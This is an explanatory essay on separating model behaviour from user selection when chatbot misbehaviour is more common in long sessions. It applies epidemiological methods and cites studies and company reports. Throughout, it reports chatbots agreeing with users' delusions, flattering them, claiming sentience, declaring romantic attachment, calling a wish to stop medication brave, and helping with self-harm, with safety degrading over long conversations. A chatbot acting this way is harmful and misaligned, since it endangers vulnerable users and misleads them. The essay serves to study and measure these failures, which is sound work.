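# Session length, user vulnerability and chatbot misbehaviour: separating what the model does from who is using it

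## Why is a higher misbehaviour rate in long sessions hard to interpret?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answers typed messages using a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of writing to continue a piece of text. People use chatbots for recipes, homework and computer code, and some turn to them for company or help in a crisis. Since 2023, journalists, lawyers and clinicians have described chatbots that agreed with a user's delusions, claimed to be conscious or assisted with self-harm. A reply is one message from the chatbot, and it counts as misbehaviour if it breaks a stated standard, as in these cases. A session is one continuous conversation between a user and a chatbot.

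Many of the described cases involve a great deal of conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) recounts the death by suicide of a 16-year-old in California who had exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health over several months. It also reports that in 2023 Microsoft temporarily capped sessions with its Bing chatbot after concluding that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

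OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) is the best-known admission that a chatbot's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over a long conversation. In its example, a user mentions suicidal intent and ChatGPT rightly suggests a hotline, but many messages later it gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI gave no rates by conversation length, so readers cannot tell how much worse long sessions were.

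Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claimed that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations. The same release included a graph of tests of up to 40 turns. According to Morrin, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because failure in them was likely, and it warned that error rates on its tests do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates for risk that emerges over time.

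In ordinary use, nobody assigns users to long sessions. Users choose to keep going, partly in response to what the chatbot writes. If misbehaviour is more common in long sessions, it may well be partly because length weakens the safeguards, but at least four processes could have produced the higher rate.

### Four processes behind one pattern

Two hypothetical users, Ana and Ben, talk to the same chatbot. In one evening, Ana receives 20 replies and Ben receives 200, and Ben's record contains more misbehaviour. Different processes could produce this result, and each would imply a different contrast between the two users.

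Long sessions may show more misbehaviour only because they contain more replies. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally well and ask for the same sort of thing, but Ana gets 20 replies and Ben gets 200. If the model misbehaves at random in 1 reply out of 100, Ana has about an 18% chance of at least one bad reply and Ben about an 87% chance, although his last reply was no riskier than his first. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, an arrow would run from session length to the number of bad replies, but not to the chance that a particular reply is bad. Dividing the number of bad replies by the total number of replies removes this problem, but it doesn't remove the effects of user selection, drift or feedback.

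User selection is the tendency of certain people to enter or stay in long sessions. Suppose now that Ben is sleepless, lonely and half convinced that his neighbours are watching him, while Ana wants a recipe. The model does worse with people like Ben from the first reply, and they also stay longer. There is some reason to expect this. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, note that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, which predisposes them to more frequent or longer chatbot use. Someone determined to extract a forbidden answer will also have a long session, because he keeps trying. In the diagram, arrows run from the user's vulnerability (a standing risk such as loneliness or proneness to psychosis) to both length and misbehaviour, but no arrow joins those two.

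To see how strong the resulting pattern can be, suppose the model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 replies to calm users and 21 of every 1,000 replies to distressed users, regardless of session length.

| | Share of replies that go to calm users | Share that go to distressed users | Misbehaving replies per 1,000, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sessions | 95% | 5% | 2 |
| Long sessions | 55% | 45% | 10 |

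The misbehaviour rate per reply is five times as high in long sessions (0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 21 = 10) as in short ones (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 21 = 2), even though session length has no effect in this example. Each group of users has the same rate in long and short sessions, and only the mix of users differs.

Drift is a change in the model's behaviour caused by the growing conversation history. In this case, Ana and Ben are alike in every respect and ask the same question in the same words, but Ana asks near the start of a session and Ben asks after 200 replies. A language model takes the earlier conversation as part of its input, so Ben's history can change the answer. Under drift, session length leads to misbehaviour through the history that builds up.

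There is direct evidence that a longer conversation can itself make models behave worse. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use and had models answer the stored messages again, with more or less of the earlier conversation included. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when given an additional 350 earlier messages. The users' messages were already fixed, so live feedback between user and model cannot explain the increase. However, only messages with at least 350 others before them could be included in the longer condition, so the two percentages may rest on somewhat different messages.

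The drift also varied by behaviour. Moore and colleagues estimated the effect of 100 more messages after adjusting for how often earlier replies showed the behaviour in question. Delusional replies rose by about 4 percentage points and relational ones, such as declarations of romantic affinity, by about 6. For sycophancy and active help with harm, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. The added messages also came from people in a spiral of delusion, so equally long conversations about something like cookery might not show the same drift.

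The remaining explanation is feedback, where the chatbot's replies change the user's state or the length of the session, which then affects later replies. Suppose Ana and Ben both start the evening mildly worried that their colleagues laugh at them. By chance, Ana's chatbot gently doubts this and Ben's agrees. Ana goes to bed. Ben grows more certain, writes something wilder, gets more agreement and is still typing at three in the morning. An analyst who first assessed them at midnight would take Ben for the vulnerable one, even though they were the same kind of person at the start. Causal diagrams can't contain loops, so a diagram of this feedback has to show each step in time separately. The first reply affects Ben's distress, which affects his next message, which affects the second reply. The first reply also affects whether there is a second reply at all.

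Dohnány and colleagues tested such a loop with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with varying levels of paranoia and the other playing a chatbot. Across 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. This makes the mechanism plausible, but they acknowledge that it cannot establish how real people respond, because no people took part.

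Real sessions mix these processes. In STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025), Ellen Hengesbach of the advocacy group U.S. PIRG describes playing a fictional patient with anxiety and depression in a conversation with a "Therapist" character on Character.AI. When she first raised the idea of stopping her medication, the chatbot asked whether she had spoken to her psychiatrist. Around 15 messages later, it called the same wish brave. Her own vulnerability cannot explain the change, because she had made it up. But in between, she had repeatedly complained about the medication, the chatbot had joined in, and her complaints had grown with its encouragement. A single session cannot show whether the change came from the length of the history, the pressure in her messages or the feedback loop between her and the chatbot. OpenAI's hotline example cannot separate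 these causes either, because although the user is the same throughout, the later request may be quite unlike the earlier one.

### Confounding, reverse causation and effect modification

Epidemiologists have long had the same trouble with drugs and diets, and their vocabulary fits chatbots well. *Causal Inference*, a textbook by Hernán and Robins (2024), gives three reasons besides chance that two things can be associated: one causes the other, they share a cause, or they share an effect and the analyst has looked only at cases selected by that effect. A strong association alone doesn't show which of these, or which mixture of them, produced it. Knowing which of the two things came first rules out only the possibility that the later one caused the earlier one.

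Confounding is the distortion that arises when two things share a cause. Hernán and Robins give the example of aspirin and stroke. Doctors are more likely to prescribe aspirin to people with heart disease, which also raises the risk of stroke, so simply comparing people who take aspirin with people who don't gives a misleading estimate of aspirin's effect. This is called confounding by indication. The problem with long chatbot sessions closely resembles it, although users choose the length of a session themselves. Distress can lead a user to talk for longer and can also make misbehaviour more likely. Hernán and Robins object to calling such associations "spurious". Long sessions in the table above do contain five times as much misbehaviour per reply, but it would be a mistake to call the difference an effect of length.

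Reverse causation usually means that the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. If a flattering endorsement of Ben's theory keeps him typing, then misbehaviour has lengthened the session. Hernán and Robins also use the term for cases where an undiagnosed illness stops a person from exercising and later makes him visibly ill, so that inactivity appears to have caused the illness. Similarly, a psychosis in its first weeks could keep a person up all night with the chatbot and also shape messages that draw bad replies. Time order helps with the first kind of reverse causation, because a bad reply at position 150 cannot have caused the 149 before it, but it doesn't help with the second, because the hidden illness began before the session.

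Collections of cases can be misleading because session length and misbehaviour both affect which conversations are included. A conversation tends to reach a newspaper, a court or a research archive either because it was extraordinarily long or because the chatbot's replies were shocking. Among these cases, length and misbehaviour can be more weakly related than they are among all sessions, or even inversely related. Press reports are therefore poor evidence of how large or small the effect of length is.

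Effect modification means that the effect of an exposure differs between groups. It is easy to confuse with confounding because vulnerability can be responsible for both. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) illustrates effect modification with a simulation. A language model imitated 1,166 Reddit users who posted heavily in forums on subjects such as paranoia and hearing voices, along with matched users from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. Each imitation then talked with a chatbot for 34 turns while a classifier scored the text for delusion-related language. The score rose for imitations of the first group and stayed flat or fell for imitations of the matched users.

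An average over the two groups could be near zero and hide the rise in the group that matters. It is also unclear how much of the rise the chatbot caused, because a language model imitating a troubled poster might escalate without encouragement. Shimgekar and colleagues provide some evidence that the chatbot contributed, since the rise was much smaller when they adjusted its replies to the current score.

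Analysts want to remove confounding but report effect modification. Hernán and Robins insist that a treatment's effect is always specific to a particular population. An estimate of the effect of session length on misbehaviour in a companionship app will not carry over to a coding assistant, even if both use the same model.

### Three questions that need different analyses

Much of the argument about long sessions comes from people who answer different questions with the same numbers.

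How often misbehaviour happens in actual use is a descriptive question, and adjusting for the kind of user would distort the answer. Conroy and Murray (2020), in *Let the question determine the methods*, defend on this ground a Danish study that asked whether a diagnosis of frozen shoulder could be a warning sign of cancer. Critics on Twitter attacked the investigators for not controlling for confounders, but nobody had proposed that frozen shoulder causes cancer. An undetected tumour behind both diagnoses is what would make the shoulder a useful warning, so adjusting for it would remove the finding. Similarly, a safety team that can read only a few conversations a day should read long ones if misbehaviour is five times as common in them, whatever the reason. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* allows for standardisation in descriptive work when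 the sample has a different mix of people from the population of interest, as a batch of donated transcripts surely would. Standardisation then matches the sample to the real mix of users, rather than making the mix the same across sessions.

Published figures help little with even this simplest question. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that an update had cut undesired replies in challenging mental-health conversations by 65%. The 65% is a relative reduction with no starting or final rate, so nobody outside the company can work out from it how many undesired replies remained.

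A model's own tendency to misbehave is how often it does so with a given kind of user, request and conversation history. To measure it, one holds the user's side fixed and varies the model. When Moore and colleagues replayed the same histories from 18 people, gpt-5.4-mini gave delusional replies in 11.2% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. In OpenAI's own tests on more than 1,000 hard mental-health conversations, its automated graders found 27% of replies from the earlier GPT-5 acceptable and 92% from the updated one. Both results are strong evidence that the model matters when the users stay the same, but neither is an estimate for the general public, because Moore and colleagues used histories from people who reported harm and OpenAI chose its scenarios for their difficulty.

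Researchers working from transcripts can hold the text constant, but they can only guess what kind of user wrote it. Two people can write similar text in very different states of mind, as Morrin points out, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

The remaining question, which is causal, is how much the rate would change if the same user had a shorter session, or no memory feature that carries facts from one session into the next. Confounding could bias this comparison, so adjustment is appropriate here. The question is also ambiguous, because "a shorter session" could mean several interventions with different effects, and researchers have to state which one they mean. Hernán and Robins describe the same problem with weight loss, whose effect on mortality depends on whether the person diets or exercises, because exercise also affects health in other ways. Microsoft's cap ended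 the conversation, whereas OpenAI has ChatGPT suggest a break during very long sessions, which the user may ignore. An engineer could also delete the earlier history while the user keeps typing, which would stop drift but leave Ben as agitated as before.

### What "it was the users" explains

When a chatbot misbehaves more in long sessions, a natural defence is that troubled or hostile people have long sessions. OpenAI came close to this when it said that distress exists in every society, so a growing user base will bring some of it into ChatGPT. That correctly explains why ChatGPT receives distressed messages, but not what it writes back.

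In the invented table, the defence is correct about the causal question. Length makes no difference once we separate calm from distressed users, so a critic who attributed the fivefold gap to drift would be wrong. If the company split every long session into ten short ones and the same people asked the same things, the number of bad replies would not change. But the answer to the descriptive question is still 10 per 1,000 in long sessions, and the model's own behaviour still differs between the two groups, since it fails distressed users 21 times as often as calm ones.

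Vulnerability can be a confounder even though the failure is the model's, because it affects misbehaviour only through how the model responds to vulnerable users. Ben's state shapes his message, and some models respond to that message worse than others. If the model in the example were replaced with one that misbehaves in 3 of every 1,000 replies to distressed users, the rate in long sessions would drop from 10 to 1.9 per 1,000, with the same users and session lengths.

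One objection is that a model has arguably met a reasonable standard if it yields only after hours of expert pressure from a hostile user. That seems fair as an argument about where to set the standard for such users, but applying it requires measuring the misbehaviour rate with them separately. Another objection is that mental illness has many causes. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, argue that genes, personality, stress and social support all interact with chatbot use, and that no single factor will explain why someone falls ill. They are probably right, and it would be rash to infer from a count of bad replies how many people chatbots have made ill. But they are discussing users' health, and whether a reply endorsed a delusion doesn't depend on whether the person who read it was already ill.

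## How should misbehaviour be counted when sessions differ in length?

The chatbot had ten times as many chances to misbehave in Ben's 200 replies as in Ana's 20, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. Epidemiologists do this with the incidence rate, which is the number of events divided by the time in which they could have happened. Suppose researchers record 6 injuries among 100 miners in three years and 6 among 100 quarry workers in six months. The miners had 300 person-years in which to get hurt and the quarry workers had 50, so the rates are 2 and 12 injuries per 100 person-years.

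The denominator of a misbehaviour rate should include only time at risk, meaning time when the misbehaviour could occur. A study of appendicitis, for example, should leave out the years it follows people who have no appendix. Chatbot studies usually count replies instead of years. If the misbehaviour is helping with suicide, most replies about pancakes don't count because they offer no opportunity for it.

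A risk, unlike a rate, is the probability of at least one event over some stated stretch, such as a session.

### How a constant rate adds up

Suppose the model misbehaves in any given reply with probability p. The chance that a reply is acceptable is then 1 − p, and the chance that n replies in a row are all acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

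At p = 0.001, the rate for calm users in the earlier table, a session of 10 replies has a 1.0% chance of containing a failure and a session of 200 replies has an 18.1% chance, even without any drift. Multiplying p by n gives nearly the same answer for short sessions but overshoots for long ones (20% rather than 18.1% at 200 replies) because it counts a session with two failures twice. A session is more likely than not to contain a failure once it reaches about 693 replies.

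The formula assumes that p is the same for every reply, that replies fail independently of one another, and that earlier replies don't affect how long the session lasts. These assumptions are not very plausible for real conversations. A chatbot that has just told a user it loves them will probably say so again, and some users get bad replies throughout a session while others get none.

When failures bunch together like this, the formula usually overstates the share of sessions affected. In the long sessions in the earlier table, 55% of users are calm, with 1 failure per 1,000 replies, and 45% are distressed, with 21 per 1,000. The average is 10 per 1,000, and putting p = 0.01 into the formula for 200 replies gives 87%. But the true share is 18% for calm users and 99% for distressed ones, which averages to 54%. For the same reason, nobody can calculate the rate per reply from the share of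 sessions with a failure without knowing how the failures are spread.

### Choosing a denominator

Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 200 replies in a week, with the same failure rate of 1 per 1,000 replies. Ana has 20 sessions of 10 replies, which take ten hours in total, while Ben has a single four-hour session.

| Measure | Ana | Ben | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 replies | 1 | 1 | Judging how risky the next reply is |
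| Chance of a failure per session | 1.0% | 18.1% | Estimating how many sessions contain a failure |
| Failures per 100 hours | 2 | 5 | Estimating how often failures occur during use |
| Chance of a failure per user-week | 18.1% | 18.1% | Estimating how many people encounter a failure in a week |

The model is the same in every cell. Ben's risk per session is 18 times Ana's only because Ana opens a new session more often.

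Counting by session still makes sense for estimating how many conversations are affected. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. It rated 0.076% as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. It estimates that, at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. But the figure doesn't show whether Claude behaved worse in long conversations or just had more chances to misbehave in them.

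An overall rate also depends on what people talk about. Sharma and colleagues studied what they call disempowerment, in which users form distorted beliefs or hand their value judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot. They found at least moderate potential for some form of it in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. If a larger share of Claude's conversations were about programming, the overall rate would fall even if Claude stayed the same.

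Hours are hard to measure. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, preferred duration to message counts because people exchange messages at a different pace by voice and by text. Text conversations had no recording to time, so they estimated duration from the gaps between messages, counting the full gap if the next message came within a minute and 15 seconds otherwise. When they tested this method on voice conversations, it broadly tracked the true length but tended to underestimate it.

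The error could be large for some users. Someone who takes three minutes to read and answer each message would spend ten hours on 200 messages, but the rule would count only 50 minutes, making the hourly failure rate twelve times too high. Hourly rates are probably best kept for voice sessions, where the recorded time is reliable.

Counting failures per relevant request comes closest to measuring the model's own tendency to misbehave. Suppose users disclose suicidal thoughts once in 1,000 messages in short sessions and once in 100 in long ones, and the model handles 10% of these disclosures badly in both. Failures per reply will be ten times as common in long sessions, although the model treats each disclosure the same. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbot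 encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of the 69 suicidal disclosures in these logs. That is roughly seven failures, or about 2 per 100,000 when counted over all 391,562 messages. The 9.9% figure is much more informative about how the chatbots handled a crisis, but it is imprecise because there were only 69 disclosures. Even if the disclosures were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 20%.

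This denominator also leaves out unprompted failures, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient during a chat about gardening. If earlier bad replies caused some of the disclosures, dividing by disclosures also hides part of the harm.

### First failures and repeated failures

An analyst can count every failure in a session or only the first one. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study questions such as how long patients live after a diagnosis, deals with first events. It uses the hazard, which here is the probability that a session with no failures so far has its first one at a given reply.

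Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied this method to nine language models. They took academic questions that a model had answered correctly and then pushed back up to eight times, for instance by appealing to an expert or being rude. The event was the first wrong answer. If h₁ is the hazard in round one, h₂ in round two and so on, the chance of getting through t rounds without a failure is

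S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

If the hazard is p at every turn, 1 − S(t) is again the accumulation formula. Over 36,951 turns, Li and colleagues found that the risk was not constant, so using the formula with a single p would have misdescribed these conversations. They tested only eight rounds of deliberate pressure on exam-style questions, which is very different from a lonely user's late-night conversation of 200 replies.

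A conversation that reached round eight without an error still counted as eight failure-free rounds. Statisticians call such a case censored, because observation stopped before any error occurred. Censoring does not bias the results when the experimenter stops everyone at the same point. But real users leave when they like, and if they tend to quit when the replies become strange, the remaining sessions will make the chatbot look safer than it is.

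The hazard can also fall without the model getting better. In the earlier example, 55% of users in long sessions are calm and 45% are distressed. If all these sessions last 200 replies, the hazard falls from 10 per 1,000 at the first reply to 3 per 1,000 by the hundredth, although no user's risk has changed. By then, most distressed users have already had their first failure and dropped out of the calculation, so about 90% of those left are calm. The fall in hazard would hide a real upward drift of the same size.

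Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change of subject from one prompt to the next sharply raised the hazard of failure, but that the total change of subject over a conversation seemed to protect against it. They took the protective effect as a sign that models adapt. A simpler explanation may be that conversations that go longer without a failure have more rounds in which to change the subject. They answer that the protective effect appears in two kinds of survival model, but they fitted both to the same conversations, so both could share the same bias.

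If the hazard may change from reply to reply, it is safer not to assume a shape for it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each step its own baseline:

log(hₜ / (1 − hₜ)) = αₜ + βx

The left side is the hazard on a log-odds scale. αₜ is a separate constant for each step, x describes the conditions and β measures how much they shift the hazard. In a study of chatbots, αₜ would show how risk changes with the reply number, and x could include the kind of user. The paper also reports the average number of steps before the first event, up to a fixed limit, which is easier to grasp than a hazard. With a limit of 200 replies, this average would be about 181 for the calm users in the example and 47 for the distressed ones.

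To measure the total misbehaviour users receive, an analyst has to count repeated failures as well as first ones. The simplest way is to calculate the rate at each reply number, such as all failures at reply 150 divided by all sessions that reached it. Users who have already had a failure stay in the calculation, so the hazard's artificial fall disappears.

Failure rates early and late in a session are hard to compare because only some sessions reach reply 150. Suppose 90% of sessions stop at 20 replies, with 2 failures per 1,000 replies, and 10% run to 200, with 10 per 1,000. The overall rate is 2.8 per 1,000 at reply 10 and 10 per 1,000 at reply 100. On a graph this would look like drift, although the rate is constant within every session. Plotting the long sessions separately would show a flat line.

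### When a few users supply most of the replies

In a hypothetical archive of chats from 20 people, 19 people received 100 replies each, one of which was bad. The remaining person received 8,100 replies, of which 810 were bad. Pooling all the replies gives 829 bad ones in 10,000, or 8.3%, although 19 of the 20 people have a rate of only 1%. Averaging the 20 personal rates gives 1.45%. The pooled rate is right for someone who has to review the replies, because it is the share of them that will be bad, but it greatly overstates how often a typical user gets a bad reply.

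Real chat archives are lopsided. Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82, and some participants had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. To keep the longest logs from dominating the results, Moore and colleagues calculated the prevalence of each type of message separately for each participant, then averaged across participants.

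Lopsided or not, replies to the same user resemble one another, and a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand replies to different people. Statisticians express the resemblance as an intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two replies to one user are no more alike than replies to two strangers, and 1 if each user's replies are all the same. With m replies per user, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor of

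1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 19 users with 1,000 replies each and a modest ρ of 0.05, the factor is about 51. The 19,000 replies then carry about as much information as 370 independent ones, and a confidence interval that accounts for the grouping by user is about seven times as wide as one that doesn't. Analysts can calculate the wider interval by clustering standard errors by user, or by resampling whole users instead of single replies. Neither method works very well with only 19 users.

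Clustering by conversation is often not enough. Li and colleagues clustered this way, but they put the same questions to all nine models, so conversations about the same hard question probably failed together. In ordinary chatbot data, one person can have hundreds of sessions, and treating each session as a new person would also exaggerate the evidence.

### Classifier errors also add up

Researchers usually have a language model classify replies because there can be millions, too many to read. The classifier makes mistakes, and these accumulate over a session just as real failures do. If one flagged reply is enough to flag a session, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable replies will flag 1.0% of clean sessions with 10 replies and 18.1% of clean sessions with 200.

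When real failures are rare, false positives can outnumber them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 short sessions and 10 of 10,000 long ones each contain one real failure, and the classifier catches all 20.

| | Short sessions (10 replies) | Long sessions (200 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a real failure | 10 | 10 |
| Clean sessions with a false flag | 99 | 1,812 |
| Share of all sessions flagged | 1.1% | 18.2% |
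| Share of flagged sessions with a real failure | 9% | 0.5% |

The classifier flags long sessions 17 times as often as short ones, although real failures are equally common per session. Per reply, real failures are one-twentieth as common in long sessions.

Phang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote. They used 25 classifiers for emotional cues, including whether ChatGPT called the user by a pet name or claimed to be sentient, and most of their scores counted a conversation as positive if any message in it was. In an appendix, they tried a correction. Let N be the number of messages that a classifier has checked in a conversation, m the number it has flagged, and K the length of a standard conversation. If N is at least K, the adjusted score is

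1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. The score is the chance that K messages drawn at random would include at least one flagged message. With K = 10, a single flag in a conversation of 200 messages scores 0.05 instead of 1, while a single flag in a conversation of 10 still scores 1. Conversations shorter than K keep their original yes-or-no score.

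Phang and colleagues applied the adjustment to their 28-day trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT, and compared users by how long they had spent with it. The general pattern stayed the same, but the heaviest users scored relatively lower than before because they also tended to have longer conversations. The any-message rule had therefore exaggerated the difference between heavy and light users without creating it. They still reported unadjusted scores in their main results because these are simpler to interpret.

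The adjustment doesn't remove false positives. A clean conversation of 200 messages will score the same on average as a clean one of 10, as intended, but both averages will still be above zero. The adjustment also lowers the score for real failures. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for suicide once in 200 messages, a score of 0.05 describes the rate reasonably well but doesn't show how serious the failure was. Phang and colleagues couldn't have used the adjustment on their data from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, because the classifier judged each conversation as a whole and so gave no count of flagged messages.

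A more direct remedy is to have people check a sample of replies. If the classifier flags a share s of real failures, a share f of acceptable replies and a share q of all replies, the true rate is (q − f) / (s − f). With 3 flags per 1,000 replies, s = 0.8 and f = 0.001, the true rate is about 2.5 per 1,000. The sample should include both long and short sessions, since a classifier that does well on short, ordinary chats may do worse on long and strange ones.

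Checking by hand can change the numbers substantially. When two members of Moore and colleagues' team reviewed every message their classifier had marked as expressing suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81. For violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82 of 133. The logs came from people in serious trouble, so such messages should be far more common than in ordinary traffic, and false alarms less of a problem.

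Classifiers can also miss more in long sessions. OpenAI has noted that signs of risk may be spread over several messages or buried in ordinary conversation, and a classifier that reads one message with a little context will overlook some of them. Judging the whole conversation at once may catch more of these signs, but it doesn't produce the count of replies that most of these calculations need.

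### OpenAI's figures per user and per message

OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania from October 2025 came with similar ones for suicide and emotional attachment, each with two denominators.

| Signs in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan) |
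| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

People can make the problem look larger by quoting the share of users, or smaller by quoting the share of messages. Sharma and colleagues mention 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. Of that number, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

The two figures for psychosis or mania also suggest that flagged messages are clustered among a small group of users. OpenAI did not say how many messages an average user sends, but suppose it is 35 a week. If the flagged messages were scattered at random, about 0.35% of users would have at least one. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, a fifth of that, so each flagged user would have about five such messages. This calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI counted users only if they showed explicit signs of planning or intent, but also counted messages with implicit signs or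 suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change these estimates considerably. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 20,000, those errors would make up half of the 0.01%.

All six numbers describe what users wrote, so none of them is a rate of misbehaviour, though they would make good denominators for one. If OpenAI published the share of suicidal messages that got a bad reply, separately for early and late in a session, outsiders could see whether ChatGPT handles such messages worse late in a session. For ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use, OpenAI has published only relative improvements, such as a fall of about 80% in undesired replies about emotional reliance.

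## Who ends up in long sessions, heavy use and accounts with memory?

Even if vulnerable users are a small minority of those who start a session, they can make up most of the people in long sessions just by leaving more slowly. Suppose 90% of users are calm and 10% are distressed. The model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 replies to calm users and 5 of every 1,000 to distressed ones, however long the session has lasted. After each reply, a calm user quits with probability 0.10 and a distressed user with probability 0.03.

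| Exchanges completed | Sessions still going | Share of remaining users who are distressed | Misbehaving replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 16% | 33% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.6% | 82% | 4.3 |

The overall rate of bad replies triples although neither group's rate changes. After each exchange, 90% of calm users and 97% of distressed users carry on, so after n exchanges the remaining calm users are 0.9 × 0.90ⁿ of everyone who started and the remaining distressed users are 0.1 × 0.97ⁿ. The ratio of distressed to calm users grows by a factor of about 1.08 (0.97/0.90) with every exchange and doubles roughly every nine exchanges. Although the two groups' continuation rates differ by only seven percentage points, the distressed tenth of users receive 27% of all replies and 65% of the bad ones.

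Comparing the first replies in long and short sessions can reveal this kind of selection. In the example, the model misbehaves in 4.3 of every 1,000 first replies in sessions that go past 50 exchanges, but in only 1.2 of every 1,000 in sessions that end within 10. Drift can't explain the gap, because a long history can't have affected the first reply. The test is less conclusive with real users, because a bad first reply might itself persuade someone to stay.

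Real users also differ in how often they open a session, what they open it for and which settings they choose.

### Who chooses to talk instead of type

Phang and colleagues ran classifiers for emotional cues on 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024. Most cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. Many of these cues concern the user, such as expressions of loneliness or affection, but some concern ChatGPT's own behaviour and could count as misbehaviour, such as claiming to be sentient. One possible explanation is that a warm human voice draws people into this sort of talk.

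The researchers could test the suspicion in their 28-day trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*), because there they decided who got voice. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial, which required them to use a specially created ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a neutral voice instructed to stay formal and emotionally distant, or an engaging voice instructed to express feelings and reflect the user's own. They also randomly assigned each participant one of three daily tasks: discussing a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for), discussing a set impersonal topic (such as how historical events shaped modern technology), or talking about anything they liked. Combining the versions and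 tasks produced nine groups of about 109 people each.

When Phang and colleagues assigned voice at random, they found no clear evidence that it led to more emotional cues. ChatGPT's own messages contained such cues more often in the text groups than in either voice group. The researchers conclude that people who want emotional engagement choose voice, and that this choice causes the high rates of these cues in ordinary use.

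That is probably at least partly right, but the choice could be of different kinds. Lonely people may prefer voice, or the same person may type when he needs a spreadsheet formula and talk when he wants company. The trial would remove both patterns because it fixed the version and, in most arms, the topic. An analyst using ordinary data has to handle the two patterns differently from each other, because comparing sessions from the same person removes the effect of his long-term loneliness but not of his reason for opening a particular session.

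Phang and colleagues suspect that people who speak to the chatbot spread their questions over more messages. If so, some of the platform gap may also come from counting by conversation.

The trial has its own weaknesses as a test of voice. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, those in the voice arms could still type, and people who talk about a set topic for a $100 payment may not open up as they would alone at night. More than 60% of recruits did not complete the trial. If people dropped out of the voice and text arms for different reasons, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were comparable at the end.

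### Who uses a chatbot heavily

Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users on the ordinary ChatGPT platform. Anyone who was among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, a real-time spoken mode, on a given day joined the heavy group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. The comparison group was a random sample of users of the same mode. All the emotional cues were more common among heavy users, and a few, such as ChatGPT using a pet name, were more than twice as common. (The paper describes over 3 million conversations and about 36 million automated classifications. OpenAI speaks of nearly 40 million interactions in its own summary, which may be a count of the classifications.)

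Phang and colleagues, however, looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English. For most cues, the typical user showed the cue in fewer than 1% of conversations or never. The top tenth of users showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use is therefore a poor proxy for vulnerability. If a study compared heavy with light users, most people in both groups would have no emotional conversations, and a small minority could account for the whole difference.

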